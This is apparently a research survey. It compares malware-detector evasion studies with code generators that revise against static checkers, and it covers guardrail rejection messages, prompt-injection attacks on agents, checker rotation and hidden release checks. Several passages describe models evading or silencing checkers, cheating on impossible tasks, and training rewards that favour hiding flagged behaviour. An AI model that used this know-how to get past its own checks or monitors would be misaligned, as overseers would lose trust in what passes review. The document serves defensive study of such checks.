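Malware authors were altering programs to get past automatic checks long before language models wrote code. Early antivirus products compared each file with signatures, which are patterns found in known malware, and malware authors responded with new variants. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes such variants as adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a classifier err) that predate the term. Researchers have since automated the process with search programs that alter a file, submit it to a fixed detector, and use the verdict to guide the next attempt. A code generator that revises against a static checker runs the same loop, so malware detection is the oldest close comparison.

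### What the search can see

Surveys of this field sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an attacker with full knowledge has the detector's design, parameters and training data, while a "black-box" attacker sees only its output. That output may be a score or only a label, and Ling and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether an attacker who sees a score counts as black-box. The difference matters here because only a score shows how close a file is to passing. Another early review, *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021), reported nearly perfect attacks with full knowledge and considered output-only attacks harder but more realistic.

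Recent results vary widely. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a research detector that converts each file to an image and retrains every month. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied Gmail, where a model identifies each attachment's file type and routes the attachment to a specialised scanner. Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, trained a stand-in model on a detector's labels, attacked the stand-in, and then tested the resulting attacks on the detector.

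| Study | Detector | Access | Queries to the detector | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | image-based research model | full knowledge | none needed | 100%, without producing files |
| Li and colleagues | the same model | score | up to 240 per file | 13% |
| Li and colleagues | research model that reads raw bytes | score | same search | over 90% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Gmail's file-type model | full knowledge | none needed | 90% |
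| Alevcan and colleagues | research model built from decision trees | labels | labels for thousands of files | up to 52.9%, without producing files |

In the first two rows, the attack with full knowledge of the detector did far better than the search guided by its score. But the attacks differed in more than access, because the full-knowledge attack changed the detector's numerical input directly, while the score-guided search had to produce actual programs. The third row shows that the choice of detector can matter just as much, since the same score-guided search did far better against a different detector.

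None of these studies uses working files to compare attackers who have full knowledge of a detector with attackers who see only its scores or only its labels, all against the same detector. *MalProtect* (2023), an earlier defence paper, considers attackers who see only the predicted output. It points out that a detector with no memory of past queries lets them keep trying until something passes.

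### Accuracy says little about resistance to search

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compare detectors more fairly in *EXE-Bench*. They trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and ran score-guided searches of up to 500 queries against those that took little enough computation to attack directly. They measure robustness as the share of altered malware that a detector still catches, averaged over increasing limits on the alterations. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is not an attack success rate.

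The best detector, which uses features chosen by experts, scored 0.80, while an image-based detector scored 0.01. On ordinary files, their F1 scores, which reflect both missed malware and false alarms, were almost equal at 0.99 and 0.97. A developer who tested them only on ordinary files would have had little warning of the difference. The same could be true of static checkers, whose published error rates mostly come from code that nobody had optimized against them.

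The image-based detector that did so badly in *EXE-Bench* uses the same type of neural network as the one that resisted 87% of score-guided attacks in Li and colleagues' study. The detectors were trained differently and attacked with different searches, so an evasion rate describes a particular detector tested with a particular search.

Retraining a detector on altered malware doesn't remove this dependence. Li and colleagues reduced the success rate of the score-guided search from 13% to about 5% with little loss of ordinary detection, but the full-knowledge attack still succeeded every time. Training against the full-knowledge attack gave no consistent protection against the score-guided one. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) reports that defences in Android malware detection also often fail against new kinds of attack.

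### When the attacker knows the rules

An experiment on disclosed signatures is the closest malware research comes to testing an explanatory rejection. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a detector modelled on commercial antivirus products. It checks a file against 236 signatures, then applies a static model, and runs uncertain cases in an emulator to observe their behaviour. The attackers started from 700 malware samples and used up to 500 queries per attack. They optimized the samples against a stand-in or parts of the system they had obtained, then submitted the results to the whole system.

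In the most robust version of the system, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. The drop was the same whether or not the attacker also had the static model. Later layers could still catch attacks that the signatures missed.

This attacker had all the signatures from the start, whereas a code generator receives one finding at a time. A checker with private rules is closer to the undisclosed signatures than one with public rules, such as Bandit, and each explanation would reveal some of the private rules. It is unknown how many findings would produce a similar drop, because the experiment compared only no knowledge of the signatures with complete knowledge.

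Ponte and colleagues did not run the search against the whole system because emulation was too slow. At about 8.1 seconds per file, 500 emulated queries would take more than an hour for each piece of malware. The static audit in the steel-mill study could check 500 programs in about 25 seconds. A slow detector limits the number of practical attempts even when no one sets a cap, but a typical static checker is too fast to have this effect.

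### Did the altered files still work?

An attack achieves little if it turns malware into a harmless or broken file. Ling and colleagues say the altered file must have a valid format, run, and still do the same harm. They found that researchers claimed most attacks on real files met all three requirements, but had inspected the results only to a limited extent. Proving this for every altered file is practically impossible, so Ling and colleagues recommend running the original and altered versions in the same isolated environment and comparing what they do.

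A further problem with attacks on numerical features is that finding features that fool a detector does not guarantee a program that fools it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets out the reasons formally. There may be no working program with those features, and editing a program to change one feature can change others as a side effect. The 100% result in Li and colleagues' study therefore shows how fragile the model is, but not that an attacker could turn every sample into working malware that passes.

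Another weakness of Alevcan and colleagues' 52.9% figure is that it counts every wrong classification after the attack, including files the detector had already misclassified. The detector misclassified 11.8% of the unaltered test files, so the attack may not have caused all of the errors.

Malware studies can overcount evasion by including broken files that pass the detector, while code-generation studies can undercount it by treating broken programs that pass the checker as successful repairs.

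Feedback also can't create a gap in a fixed checker. It can only help an optimizer find one that already exists. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) points out that if a malware detector catches every working variant a search can produce, the search must fail, however good its guidance. The same is true for code when the checker is sound.

### From research detectors to deployed products

Antivirus companies keep their systems secret, so researchers have to infer how they work. Ponte and colleagues argue that testing one component alone can underestimate or overestimate a product's security. The product may be safer than the test suggests because an earlier layer may block an attack that fools the component. It may also be less safe, because an attacker can concentrate on the few files that get through every layer.

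Nasr and colleagues had unusually good access to a deployed product because they worked with Google. They had full knowledge of the file-type model because Gmail was using the same one that Google had released publicly. Their 90% success rate is for fooling this model, not the scanners behind it, though they also showed that altered malware could pass through the whole pipeline. After Google deployed a defence, a well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even when allowed almost four times as much alteration.

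Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had earlier worked with a component of a commercial antivirus product that judges reports of a program's behaviour, not its code. When they had full knowledge of the component, their learned search evaded it almost every time at first, but almost never after several rounds of retraining. The retraining protected the component against a defined set of changes. This result is encouraging for developers who can list the likely evasions in advance, but it gives little evidence about evasions they haven't thought of.

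### Does success carry over to another detector?

A second checker would expose most evasions if they rarely carried over to it. Alevcan and colleagues found that a one-step attack on their stand-in carried over better than a ten-step attack, which peaked at 45.2%. They suggest that the longer search adapted too closely to the stand-in. That may be right, but the ten-step attack's changes were also about 21% smaller on average, which could explain some of the gap.

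Ponte and colleagues found that more attacks carried over to the real system when the attacker had optimized them against more of its components. For code, this suggests that a second checker is most useful if it works differently from the first.

Lunghi and colleagues' results fit this suggestion. Feedback from Bandit alone greatly increased the number of programs that passed both Bandit and Semgrep, but with the Qwen models it did not increase the number that both worked and were secure. Even if false alarms explain much of this difference, agreement between two similar checkers can be a poor substitute for an independent oracle.

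### Where the analogy fails

A repair doesn't help a malware author, because it removes the malicious behavior the program is meant to carry out. A code generator's task usually doesn't require the fault, so a repair gets its code past the checker as well as an evasion would, and is often easier to find.

Suppose 16 revisions of a rejected program would pass the checker, of which 15 repair the fault and one hides it. An optimizer that is equally likely to find any of them will evade the checker one time in 16. A malware author facing the same checker would ignore the 15 repairs and keep searching for the revision that hides the fault. The checker has the same gap in both cases, but the malware author is far more likely to find it.

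Malware studies also report a different quantity, which is how often a determined search can get a given file past the detector. For a code generator, the share of accepted programs that still have the fault is more useful. A checker that malware could evade 90% of the time might accept very few faulty programs from an optimizer that normally repairs the fault.

Whether a code generator repairs its code after a rejection message also depends on the model's ability. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek solved more findings than it silenced, while the smallest model silenced more than it solved.

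### When the two cases converge

The malware results apply most directly when the person using a code generator wants the forbidden behaviour. As with malware, the program then has to pass the checker with that behaviour intact, because removing it would defeat the user's purpose.

The cases also become more alike when the model can't make the repair. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, solved almost none of the tasks that involved removing `eval`. An optimizer that can't reach a real fix can find only broken or evasive programs, and functional tests will reject many of the broken ones.

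A conflict between the task and the rule can have the same effect even if the model is capable and the user means no harm. For example, a training reward might split its weight equally between the checker and functional tests, as Yao and colleagues' formula allows, while every test requires the behaviour the checker forbids.

| Program | Checker | Tests | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the behaviour openly | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
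| Removes the behaviour | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keeps it in a form the checker misses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The highest reward now goes to a program that keeps the flagged behaviour and passes the checker, which is what a malware author would want. This is evasion if the behaviour is dangerous, but the model also earns the reward when the finding was a false alarm and the program is harmless. Training on many false alarms could therefore teach the model a habit that later hides real faults, although none of these malware studies tests this.

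Models don't always evade a checker that conflicts with their task. In Lunghi and colleagues' server tasks, the models usually obeyed the checker and removed a setting the task needed. In Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, GPT-5 often cheated, but did so much less when it could pass the problem to a person. A malware author would have no use for that option, but a code generator that can report a conflict doesn't have to choose between breaking the program and evading the checker.

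## Withholding or rewording the reason for a rejection

A checker's operator can choose not to explain a rejection. A silent rejection still reveals the verdict, but it withholds the rule that was broken, the line that broke it and advice on fixing it. This keeps those details from anyone who would misuse them, but also from an honest system that is trying to fix its mistake. The best measurements of this trade-off come from tool-using agents, which send messages, make payments or change records on a user's behalf. A checker called a guardrail approves or rejects each action before it takes effect.

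### One message, two readers

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies a guardrail whose refusals all go into a conversation record that both the agent and the attacker can read. The attacker can alter the text the agent receives from the user and from its tools, and can adapt after each refusal. The guardrail keeps a copy of the user's original request that the attacker can't change.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added a line with a different bank account. The agent proposes to change both the amount and the recipient, and the guardrail rejects the call. It could reply in several ways:

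- It could send a fixed message that the request can't go ahead as it stands. The attacker learns little, but the agent gives up on the rent increase.
- It could explain that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent then looks for a second record, and the attacker can supply a false one.
- It could point out that the user's request covers the amount of the existing payment but not its recipient. The agent can correct the call, and the attacker has no condition to fake.

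When Man and colleagues ran a scenario of this kind, the agent completed the rent increase in none of five attempts with the fixed message and in four of five with a message like the last one.

### What explaining cost, and what better wording recovered

FORK adds short rules to hand-written instructions without changing the models' weights. Some rules cover what to reject, and others cover what to tell the agent. A language model writes them after reviewing contests between the guardrail and an attacker, which improves its tactics in the same way. Each contest pairs a harmful goal with a legitimate one in the same environment, so the guardrail has to block the harmful goal without blocking the legitimate one.

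The table shows results for 474 scenarios, with Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent and Qwen3-32B as the guardrail. Each scenario had five attempts, and an attack or a legitimate task counted as successful if it succeeded in any of them.

| Guardrail | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed under attack | Legitimate tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
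| Silent rejections | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Learned rules | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |
| Learned rules, but the attacker saw only a fixed message in training | 39.5% | 61.9% | 78.5% |

When the guardrail explained its rejections under the hand-written rules, attacks succeeded in about 43 more scenarios than when it gave no explanation, while only about seven more legitimate tasks succeeded. Those rules already barred the guardrail from revealing how it detects problems and from suggesting any condition an attacker could meet just by claiming to meet it. Less careful explanations might let even more attacks succeed.

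The attacker may not account for the whole increase, because a misled agent also reads the message and might use it to fix a rejected harmful call. On AgentDojo, a benchmark whose attacks don't change in response to messages, explanations raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7%. Man and colleagues contrast this small rise with the nine-point rise above, and the attacker's access to the messages is a plausible reason for the difference. But success on AgentDojo more than doubled from a very low base, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the nine points is due to the attacker.

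The learned rules brought attack success back to within 0.8 points of its rate under silence (about four scenarios), and the agent completed 9.8 points more legitimate tasks under attack. But the rules changed the guardrail's decisions as well as its messages. A further experiment used the same agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail to separate the two.

| Decisions | Message | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed under attack |
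|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 22.8% | 64.0% |
| Learned | Fixed | 22.6% | 60.1% |
| Learned | Learned | 22.1% | 86.1% |

Replacing the fixed message with a learned one, while keeping the decision rules the same, raised task completion by 26 points and did not increase attack success. This is good evidence that giving a reason can help an honest agent a lot without helping an attacker. The benefit depends on which model writes the message. Under attack, the agent completed more tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail than with no guardrail, but fewer with Qwen3-32B.

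Man and colleagues trained each version only once. They warn that an attacker who optimized against the finished guardrail might find other weaknesses. Even with the better guardrail model, more than a fifth of the attacks on this agent succeeded.

### What a safer message contains

FORK's starting instructions limit what the guardrail may write in a rejection message. The message should describe a problem that the reader can check against the user's request, the proposed action or the public record. It must not reveal a threshold, a private list, the detection method or a condition that would lead to approval. It also must not invite the reader to confirm or authorize the action, because an attacker can do that as easily as the user. If the agent tries again, the guardrail should add a new, useful fact or briefly state that the decision hasn't changed. If no safe correction exists, the message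 should make that clear.

Training added narrower rules, including one for confidential lists, such as a list of approved payment destinations. The guardrail may tell the agent that the destination it supplied isn't on the list, but it must not name or count the entries, or confirm or deny other candidates. A single denial reveals very little, but a long series can reveal the whole list. Man and colleagues note that this leak shows up only against an attacker who reads every message.

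Under another learned rule, if the guardrail has rejected an outcome, it also rejects that outcome when the agent rewords it, splits it into steps or reaches it through another tool. This probably helps to make the explanations safe, because an attacker who learns which outcome is forbidden gains little from trying another form if the guardrail recognises that outcome in every form.

### Reasons when nobody is attacking

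In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared bare denials with explanations in ordinary customer-service tasks. Their guardrail checks each tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. It takes its evidence from the company's database and a log of earlier actions, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that a customer has agreed. They proved that the guardrail approves a call only if the policy allows it, so it is a sound checker for the policy's rules if its evidence is accurate.

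Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 simulated tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. When a call was rejected, the agent received either a bare denial, which stated only that the call had not run, or feedback, which also listed the rules the call had broken and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

| Outcome | Bare denial | With feedback |
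|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions that the agent later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Denials followed by the same call, denied again | 30% | 22% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The rise in recovered actions is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the rise in completed tasks is not (p = 0.13). Without a guardrail, the models completed 72.7% of tasks. Feedback improved task completion for four of the five models. For the largest, completion fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, but this was probably chance. In 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials, the run with feedback had no denials, so feedback can't have caused those failures.

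Over 90% of denied actions never recovered, even with feedback, but many of them could not legitimately have been approved. Of the 1,613 policy denials across both conditions, 344 were for actions that the agent had already carried out or that the policy didn't allow, and 534 were for calls to tools outside the agent's interface.

No call that the Lean policy forbids ran in either condition, so feedback didn't help agents get forbidden calls past the guardrail. Feedback could still help an agent satisfy the Lean policy while breaking the company's full written policy, which the Lean version only partly covers. Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge the approved calls against the full policy, which is the closest the study comes to using an independent oracle. The judge flagged 5.6% of episodes with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.30),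 so there is no clear evidence here that feedback led to evasion. The judge is also unreliable, since an audit found that it sometimes ignored evidence available to the guardrail. Sankar and colleagues also tested the guardrail against attackers, but only with feedback, so those results can't show what the explanations revealed.

Sankar and colleagues also tried a way to return a correction instead of a reason. For 88 of the 252 denials caused by the values in a call, an automated search found a small edit and proved that the policy allowed the edited call, usually within a few milliseconds. Returning that call would reveal one acceptable action but little about the rule's limits. They ran the search after the tasks had ended, so they don't know how agents would have used the corrections.

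### Whether agents use what the reason contains

A rejection may make an agent safer simply because it blocks the action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. In their system, one model predicts the consequences of each action the agent proposes. If the predicted risk is too high, a gate blocks the action, and the agent receives the prediction and has to propose something else. In some conditions, Zhao and colleagues removed the explanation for the rejection, damaged it or replaced it with unrelated text, but kept the judgment of whether the action was risky.

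The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B on simulated digital workflows. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Condition | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Gate with the original explanation | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Gate with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Gate with the prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Gate with results from a trial run of the action | 84.7 | 78.3 |

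Unrelated text gave a slightly higher safety score than the real explanation, so the safety gain evidently didn't depend on the explanation's content. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the predictions. But task completion fell by more than ten points without the real explanation, which suggests that the agent was using it to find an acceptable way to finish the task. This matches FORK, where a better message mainly increased the number of completed tasks.

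The reversed predictions show that a safety score can be misleading on its own. The agent completed very little, so it had few chances to break rules. Broken programs that pass a static checker create the same problem.

With GLM-5.3-Flash, removing, damaging or replacing the explanation also raised safety and lowered task completion. But all three changes lowered both scores with Gemini-3.7-Flash, so that model may have needed the explanation's content to act safely.

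Explanations did little when the predictor could not block actions. When agents could consult the predictor but were free to ignore it, safety on the same workflows changed by −3.4 to +2.6 points across four models. The agents changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but Zhao and colleagues recorded a correction from unsafe to safe in at most 20% of cases. The coding models that removed a required server setting also acted on a reason without improving the result.

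Feedback also can't help with a problem that the guardrail misses, as with static checkers. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows this limit. An agent used ordinary desktop software, and when a guardrail blocked an action, the agent received a brief reason and up to two further tries. The guardrail reduced unsafe completions only from 17 to 15 of 45 tasks, and safe completions stayed at 28. In a separate test, the guardrail had also done badly at recognising hazards of this type. The experiment had no version with silent rejections, so it doesn't measure the effect of the reasons themselves.

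### What an explanation reveals about the rule

Some kinds of explanation reveal a rule almost immediately. As explained earlier, an attacker needs 1,001 scores to recover a linear filter with 1,000 features. If the filter also lists how much each feature contributed, the attacker can learn every weight from one reply about an item with all 1,000 features. Man and colleagues cite *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) for the general point that explanations expose a model's decision boundaries.

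A finding from a static checker usually reveals much less, because it covers one rule and one place in one program. How much it helps an adversary depends on its content. A finding such as "untrusted input reaches a database query" describes the fault, but a list of the functions that the checker accepts as safeguards would reveal how the checker works. FORK's instructions keep that kind of detail out of the message.

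### What hiding the rule costs

Secrecy can also harm the organisation that relies on it. Research on strategic classification studies what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that keeps its lending rule secret, so applicants have to guess it from other people's results. The paper defines the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule.

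A small mistake in the guess can do a lot of harm. Suppose applicants' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those who score 0 or more would repay a loan. Everyone can artificially raise their score by up to 2 points. A bank with a public rule can allow for this by setting the cutoff at 2, which only applicants who would repay can reach.

Now suppose the bank hides the rule, and applicants believe the cutoff is 1.9. Those who need to raise their scores stop at 1.9, and the bank turns them all down. The guess differs from the real rule only for scores between 1.9 and 2, where 0.6% of applicants started. But the bank now rejects everyone who started between 0 and 2. They make up about 48% of all applicants, and all of them would have repaid.

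In a simulation with these assumptions, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the classifier raised its error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few examples. The increase fell to about 30 points and levelled off once applicants had seen around 100. On a set of 20,222 real loan records, the increase was about 9 points with few examples and still about 4 points with 4,096.

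They also proved when secrecy must make the bank less accurate. Let *e* be the error rate under the public rule and *d* the share of applicants whose result changes when the bank hides it. Mistakes under the public rule affect only a share *e* of applicants, so secrecy can correct at most that share, and at least *d* − *e* must be new mistakes. Secrecy therefore raises the error rate by at least *d* − 2*e*, which is positive whenever *d* is more than twice *e*. When fewer results change, secrecy can improve the bank's accuracy.

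In this model, hiding the rule can change an applicant's result only from acceptance to rejection. It therefore never causes a wrong acceptance and may prevent some, but it does cause wrong rejections. The price of opacity weights both kinds of mistake equally, so a developer who considers one dangerous program much worse than several wrongly rejected ones might still choose secrecy when the price is positive.

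Two of the assumptions matter for code. The first is that the bank uses the same rule whether it is public or secret, and that rule is designed for applicants who know it. The result therefore doesn't compare the best public rule with the best secret one. The second is that nothing applicants do makes them more likely to repay, whereas a code generator can respond to a rejection by removing the fault. Withholding the reason may therefore also prevent real repairs, which the theory doesn't account for.

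### Secrecy as one layer of defence

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on a hidden design. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how the system works, as long as the key is secret. Hardt and colleagues (2016) make a similar objection in an early paper on strategic classification, which Ghalme and colleagues quote. They argue that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their data to a project that aimed to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

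The usual reply is that secrecy doesn't have to be the only defence. If a system also limits the number of attempts, withholding reasons can leave an adversary with too few attempts to learn the rule. The malware detector with 236 signatures, described earlier, supports both sides. The signatures lost about two thirds of their protection when the attacker knew them, so secrecy was clearly worth having, but once it was gone only the other layers could make up for the loss.

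FORK's results are also a reason not to rely on silent rejections. With silent rejections and the weaker guardrail model, attacks still succeeded in 30.3% of scenarios, so most of the remaining risk came from what the guardrail let through rather than from its explanations.

A system can withhold the reason for a rejection from the optimizer and still show it to people. FORK writes two explanations for each rejection: a short public message and a private record that gives the operator the rule and the evidence. Likewise, a developer who runs a code checker can keep the full findings, which they need to spot false alarms, and give the model less information.

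### From tool calls to code

None of these experiments used a static code checker, and the differences affect both sides of the trade-off.

In FORK, the agent and the attacker are separate parties, and the guardrail can write a message that helps one more than the other. In a code-writing loop, usually only the model reads the message, so the checker can't favour one reader over another. If training rewards the model only for acceptance, the same message can help it repair the code or evade the checker. Wording could still make the repair easier to find, but Man and colleagues didn't test that.

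The guardrails also have evidence that the agent can't alter, such as the user's original request or the company's database. A static checker bases its verdict on a program written entirely by the generator. This makes it harder to word a finding that the generator can satisfy only by fixing the fault.

A static checker also can't follow FORK's rule about rejecting the same outcome in every form, except where its analysis recognises equivalent programs. Explanations that are fairly safe to give when a guardrail judges effects may be riskier when a checker matches patterns. Sankar and colleagues' result applies best to a sound checker, whose rule has no gaps for an explanation to reveal.

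The agents in these studies also had only a few chances to revise an action, far fewer than a training run allows. A message that reveals almost nothing in five attempts could reveal much more over a whole run.

Tests with fixed attacks would probably miss this risk. TS-Guard, a guardrail that Man and colleagues used for comparison, returns its analysis of each rejected call. With Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent, attacks succeeded in 5.3% of cases on AgentDojo, but in 54.6% when the attacker could adapt to the messages. The adaptive attacker could also alter the user's request, so the messages aren't the only cause of the gap. Even so, a developer who tested a code checker's explanations only on existing programs would learn little about how an optimizer might use them.

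The benefits of feedback seem more likely to carry over to ordinary code generation. An agent that doesn't know why a call failed tends to repeat it, and a coding model told only "rejected" has the same problem. Withholding the reason is also a weak defence when the checker is public. Anyone can run Bandit on their own computer and read the full report, so a rejection without a reason barely slows a determined adversary. However, it does prevent a model with no other access to the checker from learning which rule and line triggered the rejection.

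## Changing the checker: rotation, hidden checks and restricted languages

Withholding the reasons for rejection leaves the checker's blind spots in place. An operator can also change the checker, or change which of its verdicts reach the optimizer. Each of these methods has its own drawbacks and can fail in its own way.

| Defence | What it changes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating checkers | which checker judges a program | building and running several | they share blind spots, or rarely change |
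| Requiring all checkers to accept | how many a program has to pass | more false alarms | they share blind spots |
| Hidden release check | which verdicts the optimizer gets | some faults come to light late | repeated use wears it out |
| Limits on attempts | how many verdicts the optimizer gets | unfinished repairs | a few attempts are enough |
| Repairing the checker | which faulty programs pass | honest solutions rejected | the search misses a gap |
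| Restricted language | which programs the optimizer may write | useful programs excluded | the rules omit a property, or the checker has a bug |

### Two checkers and their blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of faulty programs, and a program has to pass both. If their errors are independent, 1% of faulty programs get through. If both miss the same programs, 10% still get through. Most pairs fall in between. For example, if the second checker misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get through.

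Under rotation, each program faces only one of the two checkers, picked at random or on a schedule. The benefit is that a program that passes one day may fail the next. On a single attempt, though, 10% of faulty programs still get through, even if the checkers' errors are independent. If the optimizer can resubmit a program until it gets the other checker, the program only has to get past one of the two. With independent errors, 19% of faulty programs can do that, so rotation with free resubmission is worse than a single fixed checker.

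Requiring both checkers to accept a program also means rejecting more good code. If each wrongly rejects 10% of secure programs, and these errors are independent too, the pair rejects 19% of them.

All these figures describe programs that nobody has optimized against the checkers. A determined search will look for the 1% that both miss.

### Rotation in malware detection

Malware researchers call a detector that keeps changing a moving target defence. *StratDef* (2022) gives the usual argument for this approach, that an attacker learns less from probing a detector that changes. Its defence chooses strategically among several models. *Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) switches much faster. Its detector reads a processor's hardware counters while a program runs and picks one of several classifiers at random for each short interval, such as 10 milliseconds.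 A program that runs for more than a moment therefore faces many of them.

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested several of these defences, including StratDef, on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. Their simulated attackers saw only labels and didn't know that the detector might change. In a search that altered each sample until it passed or the queries ran out, evasion averaged 72% and 90% on the Android collections and 69% on the Windows one. Most defences failed after fewer than 100 to 150 queries on average. (The search altered lists of features instead of actual files, within limits meant to preserve what each program did.)

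The main reason is that most of these detectors hardly changed. When an altered sample had passed once, Rashid and Such submitted it 100 times in all. It passed every time against every moving defence except StratDef. One defence may have calculated that always using the same model was its best strategy. Another was supposed to keep generating new models, but its predictions stayed the same.

StratDef did change its answers for the same sample. In attacks that used a stand-in model, a sample that had passed once passed again 95% of the time on one Android collection, 65% on the other and 53% on the Windows programs. StratDef was among the hardest to evade in several tests, but on the second Android collection the label-guided search did far better against it than the stand-in attack had.

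The other strong defence, veto voting, uses a fixed set of models and rejects a program if any of them flags it. It held up well on all three collections, but its false-alarm rate was much higher than that of most other defences, as expected from the arithmetic for two checkers.

Before rotating or combining static checkers, a designer would therefore have to find out how much their blind spots overlap. Lunghi and colleagues' results suggest that Bandit's and Semgrep's overlap a lot. There is probably less overlap between a static checker and a test that attacks the running program.

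### Keeping one check out of the loop

A developer can also split the work between two checkers. One returns findings on every attempt, and the other runs only on the finished program to determine whether it can be released. The optimizer can still use the findings to repair its code, but it can't adapt to the release check because it never gets that check's verdicts. In ImpossibleBench, hiding all the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Leaving one checker visible should avoid some of that loss.

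The split works only as long as the release verdicts don't influence generation. If the developer responds to each refusal by asking for another candidate, the release check provides label-only feedback. Suppose it misses 10% of faulty programs, independently for each candidate. The chance that at least one faulty candidate has passed is 65% after ten and 88% after 20, even if the generator learns nothing. A developer who adjusts the prompt or the training reward after looking at the hidden results weakens the check in the same way, but more slowly.

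Machine-learning competitions have had this problem for years. In a typical contest on Kaggle, participants submit predictions for a set of examples whose answers are secret. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) explains that Kaggle uses one part of the set for a public leaderboard during the contest and the rest for the final ranking. In a contest on photo quality, 3,600 examples were used for the leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are.

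Even so, scores on the public part become less reliable with repeated use. Blum and Hardt proved that someone who starts from random guesses and exploits the published scores can inflate their score by an amount proportional to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of public examples. In their simulation with 4,000 public examples and 8,000 others, the public error rate fell well below 50% as submissions accumulated, while predictions on the other examples remained no better than chance.

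### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one. The Ladder has one setting, the step size, and handles each submission as follows:

1. It measures the submission's error rate on the hidden examples.
2. It compares this with the best error rate published so far.
3. If the new rate is lower by more than one step, it publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest whole number of steps.
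4. Otherwise, it publishes the old best again.

With a step of two percentage points, a series of submissions might go like this.

| Submission | Measured error | Has to be below | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.4% | no threshold yet | 30% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 28% | 30% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 28% | 26% |
| 4 | 24.9% | 24% | 26% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 24% | 24% |

The participant can't tell that the second submission scored differently from the first, and the difference may only be luck. The drawback is that the mechanism would also hide a real improvement in the fourth.

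With this step size, the published figure can fall only about 50 times, however many submissions there are, and all other replies repeat the current figure. This limits how many different sequences of replies the participant can receive. Counting these sequences proves that the hidden examples are unlikely to be misleading for any of the submissions that could result.

With a well-chosen step, the published figure differs from the best submission's true error rate by at most the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), even if the participant bases every submission on all the earlier replies. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises this bound by about 26%, whereas √(*k*/*n*) grows about 32-fold. Halving the bound takes eight times as many examples. Blum and Hardt also proved that no mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log *k*/*n*). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a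 shaky ladder*, narrowed the difference between these two bounds with a randomized version whose error falls as 1/*n*^0.4 instead of 1/*n*^(1/3).

Blum and Hardt reran the photo-quality contest's 1,785 valid submissions through a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and the rankings barely changed. That contest had little overfitting, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest participants. The evidence that it protects the leaderboard comes from the simulation with random guesses, where it allowed only a small bias.

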